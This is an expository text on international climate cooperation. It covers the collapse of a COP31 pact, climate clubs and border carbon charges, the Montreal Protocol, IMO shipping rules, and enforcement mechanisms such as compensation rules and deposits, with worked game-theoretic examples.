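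The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) describes two competing explanations for a pact's failure. The EU, Panama and some island states said the pact failed because it did not mention fossil fuels. The African Group and many other developing countries blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised. Jen Iris Allan, who wrote the article, reports that delegates entered the last session knowing the pact would fail and used their speeches to avoid blame. She saw the fossil fuel explanation being given to television cameras outside while developing countries were still waiting to give theirs in the hall.

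Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, hold the EU mainly responsible for the collapse. They write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, published their account, and the parts about private meetings rely on unnamed sources.

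By their account, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported its demand, while the groups opposed to it included more than 100 countries in total. The convention has fewer than 200 members, so the two figures cannot both be right. Some of the groups were divided, which may explain part of the overlap.

Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, blames neither side and argues that conference presidencies focus too much on cover decisions and too little on the negotiations themselves.

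The consensus rule makes it hard to assign blame. The EU and its allies would not accept a text that left out the fossil fuel transition, and the Arab Group and other large groups of developing countries would not accept one that included it. The presidency left it out, so the EU refused publicly. If the presidency had included it, the EU's opponents would have had to refuse instead. An earlier, less visible threat to refuse may have shaped the text as much as the final refusal did.

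The unpaid finance is a weaker explanation for the collapse itself if Chatterjee and Kung are right that most of those who complained about it would have accepted the pact. It may still have mattered earlier, since countries that felt cheated over money had less reason to compromise on fossil fuels.

A participation threshold would have let the supporters of a fossil fuel transition bind themselves without the others' consent. About 80 countries did something similar at COP31 when they signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. No country could veto that pledge, but it placed no obligation on countries that didn't join.

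The consensus rule also did less damage where governments could settle one subject at a time. They adopted separate decisions on adaptation, climate finance and help for workers in declining industries, although Chatterjee and Kung consider most of these decisions weak. Governments could not agree on several other items, including how the convention should make its decisions, so those items go to the next conference.

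## Dealing with countries that stay outside: climate clubs and border charges

When the countries that support a measure go ahead without the others, the others can free ride. Members can respond by making it expensive to stay out. The best-known plan for this is in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015).

Each member of Nordhaus's club would keep its carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a ton. To penalize countries for staying out, members would also put the same tariff, perhaps 2%, on everything they import from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making it. A country that charges half the agreed price would pay the full tariff, because Nordhaus wants each government to face a plain choice between joining and not joining.

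He would exempt very poor countries until they reach middle income. Unlike Cramton and colleagues, he leaves out payments between members, because he thinks they make agreements unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can form a majority and award themselves 110 each, leaving 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the renegotiation can continue without end.

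### One country's decision to join

Suppose five of ten identical countries have formed a club and a sixth is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it 3, after subtracting the climate benefit of its own cuts. Each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.7, so staying out would cost the sixth country 3.5, which makes joining the better choice.

A low tariff can also benefit the country that imposes it, because a large buyer that taxes imports forces foreign sellers to accept a lower price. If each tariff brings the importing country 0.2, the sixth country would gain 0.8 from taxing the four remaining outsiders, so joining would cost it only 2.2.

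Now suppose outsiders retaliate with tariffs of the same size. If the sixth country stays out, it still loses 3.5 but earns 1 from its own tariffs on the five members, so its net loss is 2.5. If it joins, it pays the 3 and loses another 2 in a tariff war with the four outsiders, for a total loss of 5, so it now stays out. The table repeats the calculation for clubs of other sizes.

| Members already in | Stay out | Join | Stay out, with retaliation | Join, with retaliation |
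|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| 5 | −3.5 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| 7 | −4.9 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| 8 | −5.6 | −2.8 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| 9 | −6.3 | −3.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 |

If outsiders don't retaliate, a country joins once three others have, and the club then grows until it includes every country. If they do retaliate, no country wants to join until eight others have, because a member of a small club is in a trade war with most of the world. A country outside a large club is in the same position, so every country wants to be on the larger side.

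Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, find in a theoretical model that retaliation stabilises clubs above a certain size and breaks up smaller ones, while having no club is always stable. In their simulations of world trade, retaliation substantially reduced the prospects for cooperation. They conclude that trade penalties may help to complete a climate coalition that is already large, but this does not explain how a coalition becomes large.

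### How high a carbon price a tariff can support

Nordhaus would amend international trade law to allow the club's tariff and forbid other countries to retaliate against it. That is a lot to assume, because the World Trade Organization normally changes its rules by consensus, so the countries facing the tariff would have to agree.

On that assumption, he simulated 15 countries and regions using 2011 data. In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other high-income countries have already joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

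| American choice | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Join | −1.2 | 35.5 |

The United States would gain most of the 35.5 by taxing the remaining outsiders, and this gain would disappear if they all joined. The United States would still do better by joining (−1.2) than by staying out (−8.6).

Nordhaus then tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. These are some of the results.

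| Carbon price | Tariff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | Nobody joins |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of the 15 regions join |
| $25 | 3% | The club achieves all of the possible gain |
| $50 | 2% | About 3 regions join, and they keep changing |
| $50 | 6% | 13 regions join |
| $100 | 9% | About 4 regions join, and they keep changing |
| $100 | 10% | Some regions still stay out |

The tariff works well at low carbon prices and badly at high ones. In his model, a carbon price of $100 cuts emissions four times as much as a price of $25, but the cost rises with the square of the cuts, so it is 16 times as high. The loss that a given tariff imposes on a country outside the club stays the same. At medium tariffs, a club that requires a price of $100 ends up with a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that requires $50, because so few countries join it.

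Tariffs also don't settle which carbon price countries should adopt. If a ton of emissions does $25 of damage, South Africa would like a common price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. Under a uniform common commitment, every country would be held to South Africa's $9, the lowest of these prices.

### Models in which outsiders hit back

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let outsiders retaliate and still get a club that includes every country. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, with trade data from 2014. A few founders commit to the club first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members set the import and export taxes that benefit them most at the outsiders' expense. Set without any climate motive, these taxes are about 17% on a typical product, far more than Nordhaus's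 few percent. Outsiders retaliate with the taxes that benefit them most.

The table shows the highest carbon price at which every country would join. Since no country stays out at that price, no member has to impose the penalty.

| Founders | Highest carbon price | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |
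| (Best possible policy) | $156 | 41.0% |

The club grows in steps. When the EU and the United States start it, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join first. Their tariffs then add to the penalty for staying outside, which brings in the next group. India and Australia join last.

These results are more hopeful than those of Hagen and Schneider, largely because the founders are big and stay committed. The EU alone produced about a quarter of world output in the 2014 data. In the ten-country example, eight committed founders would likewise be enough to bring in the other two. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that each founder ends up better off than before, but a real founder would have to endure the tariff war while the club was still small. They also assume that leaving a large club damages a country's reputation, although they confirm that no country would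 want to leave the final club on its own even without this damage.

A climate club can also be better without some countries. Bourany (2024) models the trade-off between having a few members with a high carbon tax and many members with a lower one. The best club in the model includes most of the world but not a handful of fossil fuel producers, with a carbon tax of $110 and a 50% tariff on outsiders.

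Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested in a laboratory whether people would dare to start such a club. They used only games in which linking trade to the public good could make everybody better off. Even so, players did not always try to link the two, and when they did, they sometimes ended up in a trade war. Linking worked better when trade was worth a lot compared with the public good, because losing trade then hurt more.

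The risk of a trade war also depended on the voting rule. It was highest when a single player could impose the link on everybody, and very low when the link needed a majority vote and everyone who voted yes had to contribute. The majority rule works like a participation threshold, because the penalty starts only once enough members have committed to contribute.

### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest case for trade penalties comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. It first limited and later phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped producing almost all of the original chemicals.

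From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could not import the chemicals it controlled from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Governments also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided that customs officers could not enforce such a ban. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

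The treaty's entry threshold of two thirds of world consumption supported these limits, because an outsider stood to lose most of its market from the first day. The threshold also gave the treaty the large starting group that Hagen and Schneider consider necessary.

Poorer countries also got ten extra years to make their cuts, and from 1991 the treaty's fund covered their extra costs. The richer members set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and made a conditional pledge to add up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

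The rival explanation is that the treaty succeeded because its task was easy. A few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, was already developing substitutes that it could sell at a profit. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. On that estimate, the United States had enough reason to make the cuts without the threat of a penalty.

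That accounts for the United States better than for China or India, which had fast-growing refrigerator industries and less to fear from skin cancer. They held out until they were offered money. The fund and the trade limits arrived at about the same time, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. Taiwan's case is slight evidence that the trade limits mattered. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could neither join the treaty nor draw on the fund, but it adopted the controls anyway to protect its exports. Hagen and Schneider cite Barrett for the view that the threat of trade restrictions helped to secure full cooperation.

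Trade penalties also work better when substitutes are cheap. In the ten-country example, a tariff loss of 3.5 is enough to make a country join if its cost is 3, but not if its cost is 12. Replacing a refrigerant costs an economy far less than replacing most of its coal, oil and gas, so the Montreal Protocol is weak evidence that the same penalties would work in a climate agreement.

### Europe's border charge

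The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a border charge on carbon, not a club tariff. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in producing these goods, at the price European factories pay for emission permits. The main aim is to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price.

Suppose a country emits 400 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and exports €50 billion of goods to the EU. The exports include 2 million tons of steel, and making each ton emitted 2 tons of carbon dioxide.

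| | Border charge at €75 a ton | Club tariff of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | 4 million tons of emissions | €50 billion of goods |
| Cost | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| If the steel for Europe becomes half as dirty | €150 million | €1.5 billion |
| If the country cuts its other emissions by half | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| If it adopts the full carbon price at home | Nothing | Nothing |

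The border charge covers 1% of this country's emissions. It gives the steelmaker a good reason to cut its emissions, but gives the government little reason to act on power stations or cars. The club tariff gives the steelmaker no such incentive, but it gives the government a strong reason to join the club.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that if every country adopted the border taxes that suited it best, on top of a carbon tax that reflected only the damage to that country, world emissions would fall by another 1.3%. That is 3.4% of the further reduction that full cooperation would bring. Industries that trade little cause over 80% of the world's production emissions, and border taxes do not apply to goods that never cross a border. Lower demand also makes fossil fuels cheaper, so countries without a carbon price burn more of them.

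The model taxes each industry at its national average emissions rate, so a single firm gains nothing by cutting its own emissions. The European charge partly avoids this problem because an importer can report a plant's actual emissions. However, an exporter can send steel from its cleanest plant to Europe and sell the dirtier steel elsewhere.

The EU deducts any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home, which in effect makes other governments a conditional offer. A government that adopts a carbon price can collect the €300 million itself, and otherwise the money goes to Europe. But a government could also keep the money by taxing only the steel it exports to Europe and leaving the other 99% of its emissions untaxed, which weakens the offer.

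The charge has applied to goods imported since 1 January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. Under rules the EU amended in 2025, importers start buying certificates for those goods in February 2027 and must hand them in by the end of that September. Companies that import less than 50 tons of covered goods a year are exempt, except for electricity and hydrogen. European factories still get most of their permits free, so the EU reduces the charge on imports to match. For 2026, importers pay for only 2.5% of the emissions from a foreign plant that is as clean as the EU's benchmark. If the plant is dirtier, they also pay for the excess. The discount falls to zero by 2034, so the first year's imports cannot show how the full charge will work.

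Other governments have responded in different ways. Britain plans its own border charge from January 2027. Turkey and India are building carbon markets, partly to keep the revenue at home. Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. The United States negotiated, and in August 2025 the EU promised to look for more flexibility in how the charge applies to American firms. According to the European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world*, the share of global emissions under a carbon price rose from 24% to 28% between 2024 and 2025. China's extension of its carbon market beyond power stations is one of the main changes, and China had its own reasons for it, so the title may overstate the EU's influence.

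Many developing countries consider the charge unfair. At COP31 they complained that the proposed Antalya Pact did too little about such measures, as Chatterjee and Kung report, and the separate talks on the side effects of climate policy ended without agreement. Under UN climate treaties, richer countries should do more because they have emitted more and can afford it, but under the border charge a German steelmaker and an aluminium smelter in Mozambique face the same price. In the applied studies that Hagen and Schneider review, border charges shift a substantial part of the cost of cutting emissions onto developing countries, partly by lowering the prices their exporters receive.

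The EU can reply that its own factories also pay and that exempting poor countries would encourage dirty production to move there. Exempting only the very poorest, as Nordhaus suggests, would weaken the charge little, since they make little of the world's steel and cement. The EU could also return the revenue to poorer exporting countries to pay for cleaner plants. The Montreal Protocol combined its trade limits with a fund for poorer countries and extra time for them to comply, but the European charge came with no comparable fund.

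### Clubs without penalties

The official Climate Club shares little with Nordhaus's proposal except the name. The G7 agreed to set it up in 2022, and 36 countries launched it in December 2023, according to the International Energy Agency. The Climate Club's *Update for the Steel Committee* (2024) describes it as an open discussion forum with 38 members and an initial focus on steel and cement. The club's work includes the OECD's *Climate Club Financial Toolkit 2026 Update* (2026), which collects ways for developing countries to finance cleaner heavy industry.

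The club has no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. Members give up nothing by joining, which may be why it attracted 38 of them, but countries that stay out lose only a seat at the meetings. The club's work can still make later agreements easier, for example by agreeing on a definition of low-emission steel.

China, Brazil and the EU started a newer group, the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, at the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. In the group's founding declaration, the Brazilian government calls it an initiative for sharing experience on carbon pricing, measurement and accounting. According to ICAP, a network of governments that run carbon markets, 17 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. The Chinese news agency Xinhua counted only 13 full members and 34 observers in November 2026, after Indonesia and South Korea joined at COP31. The World Resources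 Institute's *WRI Calls For Greater Developing Country Participation in Global Carbon Market Coalition* (2026) argues for more developing countries to join.

This coalition has no penalties either, but it includes China and the EU, two of the three founders in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's most effective club. Its working groups will compare how members measure emissions and treat carbon credits. The EU needs these comparisons to decide how much to deduct from its border charge for carbon prices paid abroad. Any future club would also need them to check whether members were keeping to the agreed price.

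### Shipping, and threats against supporters

International shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve rules called the Net-Zero Framework. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025) describes them as the first to combine mandatory emissions limits and a carbon price across an entire industry. A ship whose fuel was too dirty would pay $100 or $380 a ton, depending on which of two limits it exceeded. The money would go into a fund to reward clean fuels and help developing countries.

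Shipping should suit a climate club well. Countries that adopt the IMO's pollution rules can inspect any ship that enters their ports, whatever flag it flies, so an owner cannot avoid the rules by registering a ship in a country that stayed out. Opponents therefore had little to gain from refusing to join and had to stop the rules from taking effect.

On 10 October 2025, a week before the planned vote on final adoption, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation issued a joint statement against the framework. They said the United States was considering measures against countries that supported it, including port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision, and delegates agreed by 57 votes to 49. IMO (2025) announced that the session would resume in a year. Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets,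 abstained, although the EU backed the framework.

The American threat reversed the purpose of a conditional pledge by promising to penalize any country that helped provide the public good. It was well suited to a vote because a small penalty can outweigh a large benefit when a country's vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. If the framework is worth 10 to a small country and its vote has a 5% chance of being decisive, voting yes is worth 0.5 to it on average, so a penalty of 1 is enough to change its mind. A country whose threat works also loses nothing by making it, because it never has to carry it out.

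The procedure also helped the opponents, because adoption would have required two thirds of the votes and delay needed only a simple majority. Five countries switching sides would have reversed the result. Nobody has shown how many votes the threats changed, since some governments also had doubts about the cost of clean fuel or how the fund would be used.

The campaign continued into 2026. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at the committee's spring meeting, and that Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told them "we have to rebuild trust". Blenkey, in *More to MEPC 84 than NZF*, attributes the lack of a decision to American work with a "silent majority" of countries.

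The committee deferred the framework again on 4 December 2026, this time without a vote. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries supported the core design but a handful prevented progress. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue would make it harder to agree later on guidelines and certification.

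Delegates approved an outline for a replacement text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The outline starts with a single limit on fuel emissions, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and doesn't set the level of either. Companies that miss their target could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund as the original would have required. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, notes that the original framework is technically still under consideration, but Dominguez expects the talks in April 2027 to deal with the new text.

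Something similar had happened with airlines in 2012, when the EU began to require emission permits for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. China held up orders for European aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid US airlines to take part. The EU suspended the requirement for those flights by the end of the year.

This was partly foreseeable from economic models. Hagen and Schneider cite a 2017 study by Böhringer and Rutherford, which found that even a trade war would not push the United States back into the Paris Agreement, because its market is too large. A country whose market others depend on can resist a club's penalties and impose its own on the club's smaller members.

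Supporters of the shipping rules could make such threats less effective. A secret ballot would stop anyone from punishing a country for its vote, but citizens would no longer know how their own government had voted. Supporters could also publish a conditional pledge to protect each other, under which port fees on one member's ships would bring matching fees from all the others. Penalizing Tuvalu, which costs little now, would then bring fees from a group that includes the EU. The pledge would depend on members keeping their word under pressure, and Greece and Cyprus did not hold to the EU's position in 2025.

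Large ports can also act without the IMO. Since 2024, the EU has required ships to hold permits for all their emissions on voyages within Europe and half of those on voyages to or from elsewhere. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a single set of IMO rules to replace such regional charges. Each further delay at the IMO therefore gives regional regulators more reason to go ahead and the industry more reason to press for a global deal.

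## Holding parties to a pledge once its condition is met

Parties to a conditional pledge have to keep it just when doing so becomes expensive. Countries that had promised to respond to port fees on each other's ships, for example, would have to act once those fees were imposed. A party can fail to keep its pledge in three ways after the condition is met. It may be unable to deliver, as Japan might have been if its pledge to cut emissions by 25% had been in force when it lost its nuclear reactors. It may be able to deliver but choose not to, or it may leave the agreement.

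Each failure needs a different response. A harsh penalty cannot make a country do more than it is able to, but a country that could do more and prefers not to will also blame a recession. A country that chooses to fall short will stop only if it loses more from the penalty than it saves by falling short. A country that leaves the agreement escapes any penalty that applies only to members. Enforcement matters even when an agreement is well designed. In the Munich experiment, investments dropped without it.

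### Why cutting back is an awkward punishment

Members of an agreement can always punish a cheat by doing less themselves. In the two-country game, suppose A and B have both promised 0.6 and A does only 0.3 this year. If B responds by doing only 0.3 next year, each country gets a payoff of 0.721. If B instead forgives A and both go back to 0.6, each gets 0.748. A will point this out, and B will want to agree because it gains too. Since A can foresee this, the threat of punishment does not deter it.

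In *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) raise this objection to tit-for-tat. They look instead for a renegotiation-proof punishment, one that the parties would not all prefer to drop when it came due.

With more than two countries, responding to a breach by doing less also hurts the countries that kept their word. If B responds to A's shortfall by emitting more, C suffers the damage from both countries' extra emissions. Trade penalties can be aimed at the offender, which is one reason treaty designers like them.

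### Linear compensation

Under the rule that Heitzig and colleagues propose, the total that countries owe never changes. After a shortfall, only the shares change:

new liability = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor

A country's liability is what it owes in a given period. Its shortfall is the liability minus what it did, or zero if it did more than it owed.

Suppose A, B and C have each agreed to cut emissions by 30 units per period, and the factor is 1.5. Each unit cut saves each country 1. The cost of cutting one more unit rises linearly with the total cut and reaches 3 at 90 units. That total is best because the last unit costs as much as it saves the three countries together. The countries can trade permits, so one that owes more than it wants to cut at home can pay another country to cut the rest.

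In period 1, A does 24. Its shortfall is 6 and the average shortfall is 2, so in period 2 A owes 30 + (6 − 2) × 1.5 = 36, while B and C each owe 30 + (0 − 2) × 1.5 = 27. The last two columns compare payoffs with a period in which all three do 30.

| Period | A does | B does | C does | Total | Change for A | Change for B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 84 | +11 | −5.8 |
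| 2 | 36 | 27 | 27 | 90 | −18 | +9 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

In period 2, A in effect buys 3 units from B and 3 from C. B and C profit from the penalty, so they do not want to waive it. A has nothing to offer them in return for waiving it, because no other plan would give the three countries a higher joint payoff.

Whether a later loss of 18 outweighs an immediate gain of 11 depends on A's patience. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. Heitzig and colleagues prove that if countries benefit equally and the factor is greater than 1/δ, the rule deters every shortfall, whether by one country or by several acting together. A factor of 1.5 is therefore enough if δ is above two thirds. Countries that benefit less have more reason to cheat. If A gained nothing from the cuts while B and C gained 1.5 per unit, the factor would have to exceed 1.5/δ.

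A could also keep refusing and do 24 in every period. The amount B and C each owe would then fall from 30 to 27, then 24, then 21. From period 3 on, A would be worse off than if everyone had done 30, and by the end of period 5 it would have lost more than it had gained, so B and C never have to threaten to abandon the agreement for good.

The rule does not require anyone to decide whether A was unable or unwilling to deliver. A small accidental shortfall brings a small penalty, and the country returns to its target as soon as it has made up the shortfall. The later paper on conditional laws by Heitzig and colleagues suggests that smooth schedules could deter broken promises in a similar way.

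The proof assumes that countries discount the future alike, know the best total, and can all see after each period what every country did. A country that can hide its emissions has no visible shortfall to make up. The permit market also has to work well enough that cutting the last unit of emissions costs the same everywhere. The most awkward assumption is that there is no limit on how far a country can reduce its contribution. In the example, B and C would owe nothing by period 11, and after that the rule would have them emit *more* than they would without any climate policy. If emissions and the damage they can do are both limited, the prospect of further escalation may no longer deter a patient enough cheat, and the result depends on the actual costs and benefits.

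### Leaving a deposit

Another approach is to collect deposits in advance. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a scheme in which each party first decides whether to pay a deposit. If everyone pays, the parties that then contribute their share get their deposits back, and the others lose theirs. If anyone refuses, those who paid get a refund and no one is bound to contribute.

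In the two-country game, a country that drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while the other stays at 0.6 gains 0.027, so a deposit of 0.03 is enough to stop it. Paying the deposit is safe because it is returned if the other country does not pay, and worthwhile because a refusal leaves both countries at 0.721 instead of 0.748. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed 0.054.

When parties back their pledges with deposits, nobody has to harm themselves to punish a broken pledge, because whoever holds the deposit keeps it. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter and certain enough to be believed, and that deposits can meet both requirements.

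Laboratory tests support the use of deposits mainly when an agreement requires everyone to join. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), players chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before deciding what to contribute. When the agreement required everyone to join, the group achieved nearly 100% of the possible gain. When it required only some of the players, deposits worked far less well and sometimes did harm. A deposit binds only those who pay it, so it does not address the resentment towards outsiders that made the Amsterdam volunteers vote down small organisations.

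In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that the deposit scheme remained highly effective when players were unsure how much the public good was worth. Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable helped. Cherry and McEvoy think that paying them helped players coordinate. A student who has just seen four others pay has better evidence of their intentions than a promise would give, but a finance ministry facing a bill of several billion may care more about the amount at stake.

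Long agreements raise a further problem if everyone knows the final year. Nobody can punish cheating in that year, so selfish parties will all cheat. Then nothing that happens in the year before can affect the last one, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, prove that parties can avoid this by adding to their deposits over time and getting them back at the end. The sum at stake in the final period must be at least what a party could gain by cheating then, which is 0.027 in the two-country game. In most of the standard Prisoner's Dilemmas they examined, an agreement lasting two or three periods was long enough.

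Even when every party keeps its pledge, deposits cost their owners the return the money could have earned elsewhere. Collecting deposits late minimizes this cost, but a party that has deposited little can withdraw at little cost. Salizzoni and colleagues therefore recommend collecting earlier where withdrawal is the main danger.

They also show that deposits allow a milder response to cheating. Suppose eight players can each put one unit per round into a pot that is multiplied by four and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player gains a net 3 units per round. If one cheats and everyone then stops contributing, all eight get nothing. If four of the others keep contributing, the group still gains a net 12 units per round, but the cheat receives 2 of them without paying. The deposit has to be larger to make up for this leniency, but the group doesn't have to abandon the project to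 punish one member.

This requires an intermediary who will reliably return the money to those who kept their word and refuse it to those who did not. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme moves the need for commitment from the players to this intermediary. They suggest that governments could deposit their own bonds, but a government can default on its bonds, so foreign currency would be safer.

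### Reviewing pledges without penalties

The Paris Agreement has no deposits or fines. Countries report on their progress, and experts and other governments review the reports. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effects of such a review with 195 students in Magdeburg (*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, 2016).

Each group of five players had 100 chips. A quarter of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute and the rest cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. The risk of this loss fell steadily above 50 chips, reaching zero at 100. Selfish players would contribute nothing and end up with €14.50 each, whereas full cooperation would give them €24 each.

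The players first chose a target for the group, then pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In most groups the players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect payoffs.

| When players graded each other | Proposed group target | Lowest and highest group contributions |
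|---|---|---|
| Never | 79 | 35 and 78 |
| After the pledges | 13 higher | 54 and 85 |
| Between the two contributions | 6 higher (not significant) | 30 and 92 |
| After both contributions | 13 higher | 25 and 95 |

Grading made people propose higher targets, and groups with higher targets made higher pledges. Grading had a much weaker effect on what people actually gave. The effect was largest when the grades came at the end. Average contributions were then 19% higher than without grading, which lowered the risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. Even that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.11), and the other two kinds of review made no clear difference to contributions.

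The grades were sensible. Once players could see contributions, they ignored each other's pledges or marked down those who had pledged a lot and given little. But a bad grade carried no penalty. Six of the 39 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain, and these had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had almost no such members. After seeing someone free ride, the more cooperative members gave less in the second stage, which is the same awkward punishment as before.

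Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments should keep the review and add something stronger. Their players faced an easier task than governments do, because everyone pledged in chips and could see exactly what the others gave. One possible addition is more frequent negotiation. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) reports experiments and simulations in which negotiating more often helped, but the Paris rule that each new pledge should go further than the last did not.

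### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's withdrawal

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. It also lost the right to sell permits and had to submit a plan for returning to compliance. A committee with its own enforcement branch judged each case.

Victor's *Enforcing International Law* criticises the practice of agreeing on commitments first and leaving enforcement for later. The Kyoto Protocol's history fits this pattern. Governments adopted its limits in 1997 and settled the penalties only in 2001. Penalties could become legally binding only through an amendment, which governments never adopted.

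The 30% surcharge resembles linear compensation, except that it leaves the other countries' obligations unchanged. In the example with three countries, A would owe 30 + 1.3 × 6 = 37.8 after its shortfall, while B and C would still owe 30 each. The total of 97.8 is more than is worth doing, so all three could gain by agreeing to reduce it. Worse, as Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou point out, a country that never makes up its shortfall goes unpunished, because the amount it owes just grows. Even for a country that intends to make up its shortfall, 30% over five years is like borrowing at 5.4% a year, a rate that a government with an election coming may accept.

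Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. Its limit for the five-year period was about 2.8 billion tons and it emitted about 3.5 billion, so as a penalty it would have lost roughly 0.9 billion tons from its next allowance. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion, and he complained that the protocol did not cover the United States or China. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended.

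Canada would probably have escaped the penalty even if it had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol. The penalty was a deduction from a country's emissions limit for the next period, and each country had to agree to that limit. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but accepted no limit for the second period, so there was nothing to deduct a penalty from.

The paper on conditional laws suggests that citizens could sue a government that ignores its own climate law. This failed in Canada, where parliament passed a law in 2007, against the government's wishes, requiring the government to meet the Kyoto target. Environmentalists sued, but a federal court ruled in 2008 that the matter was for politicians to decide, and parliament repealed the law in 2012. In 2019, however, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by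 the end of 2020, which it narrowly did. A conditional law should therefore state who may sue and what a court can order, though a later parliament can still repeal it.

China and others criticised Canada's decision to withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, but nobody penalised it. The remaining countries did not relax their own efforts for 2008 to 2012, and all 36 met their limits, nine by buying credits. Many did so easily because communist industry had collapsed or because of the recession after 2008, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would have reacted if meeting the limits had been expensive. Cooperation weakened afterwards, when Japan and Russia refused new limits on the grounds that large emitters had none.

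### American departures

The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost re-election. Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left on 27 January 2026. That same month he ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty underlying both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

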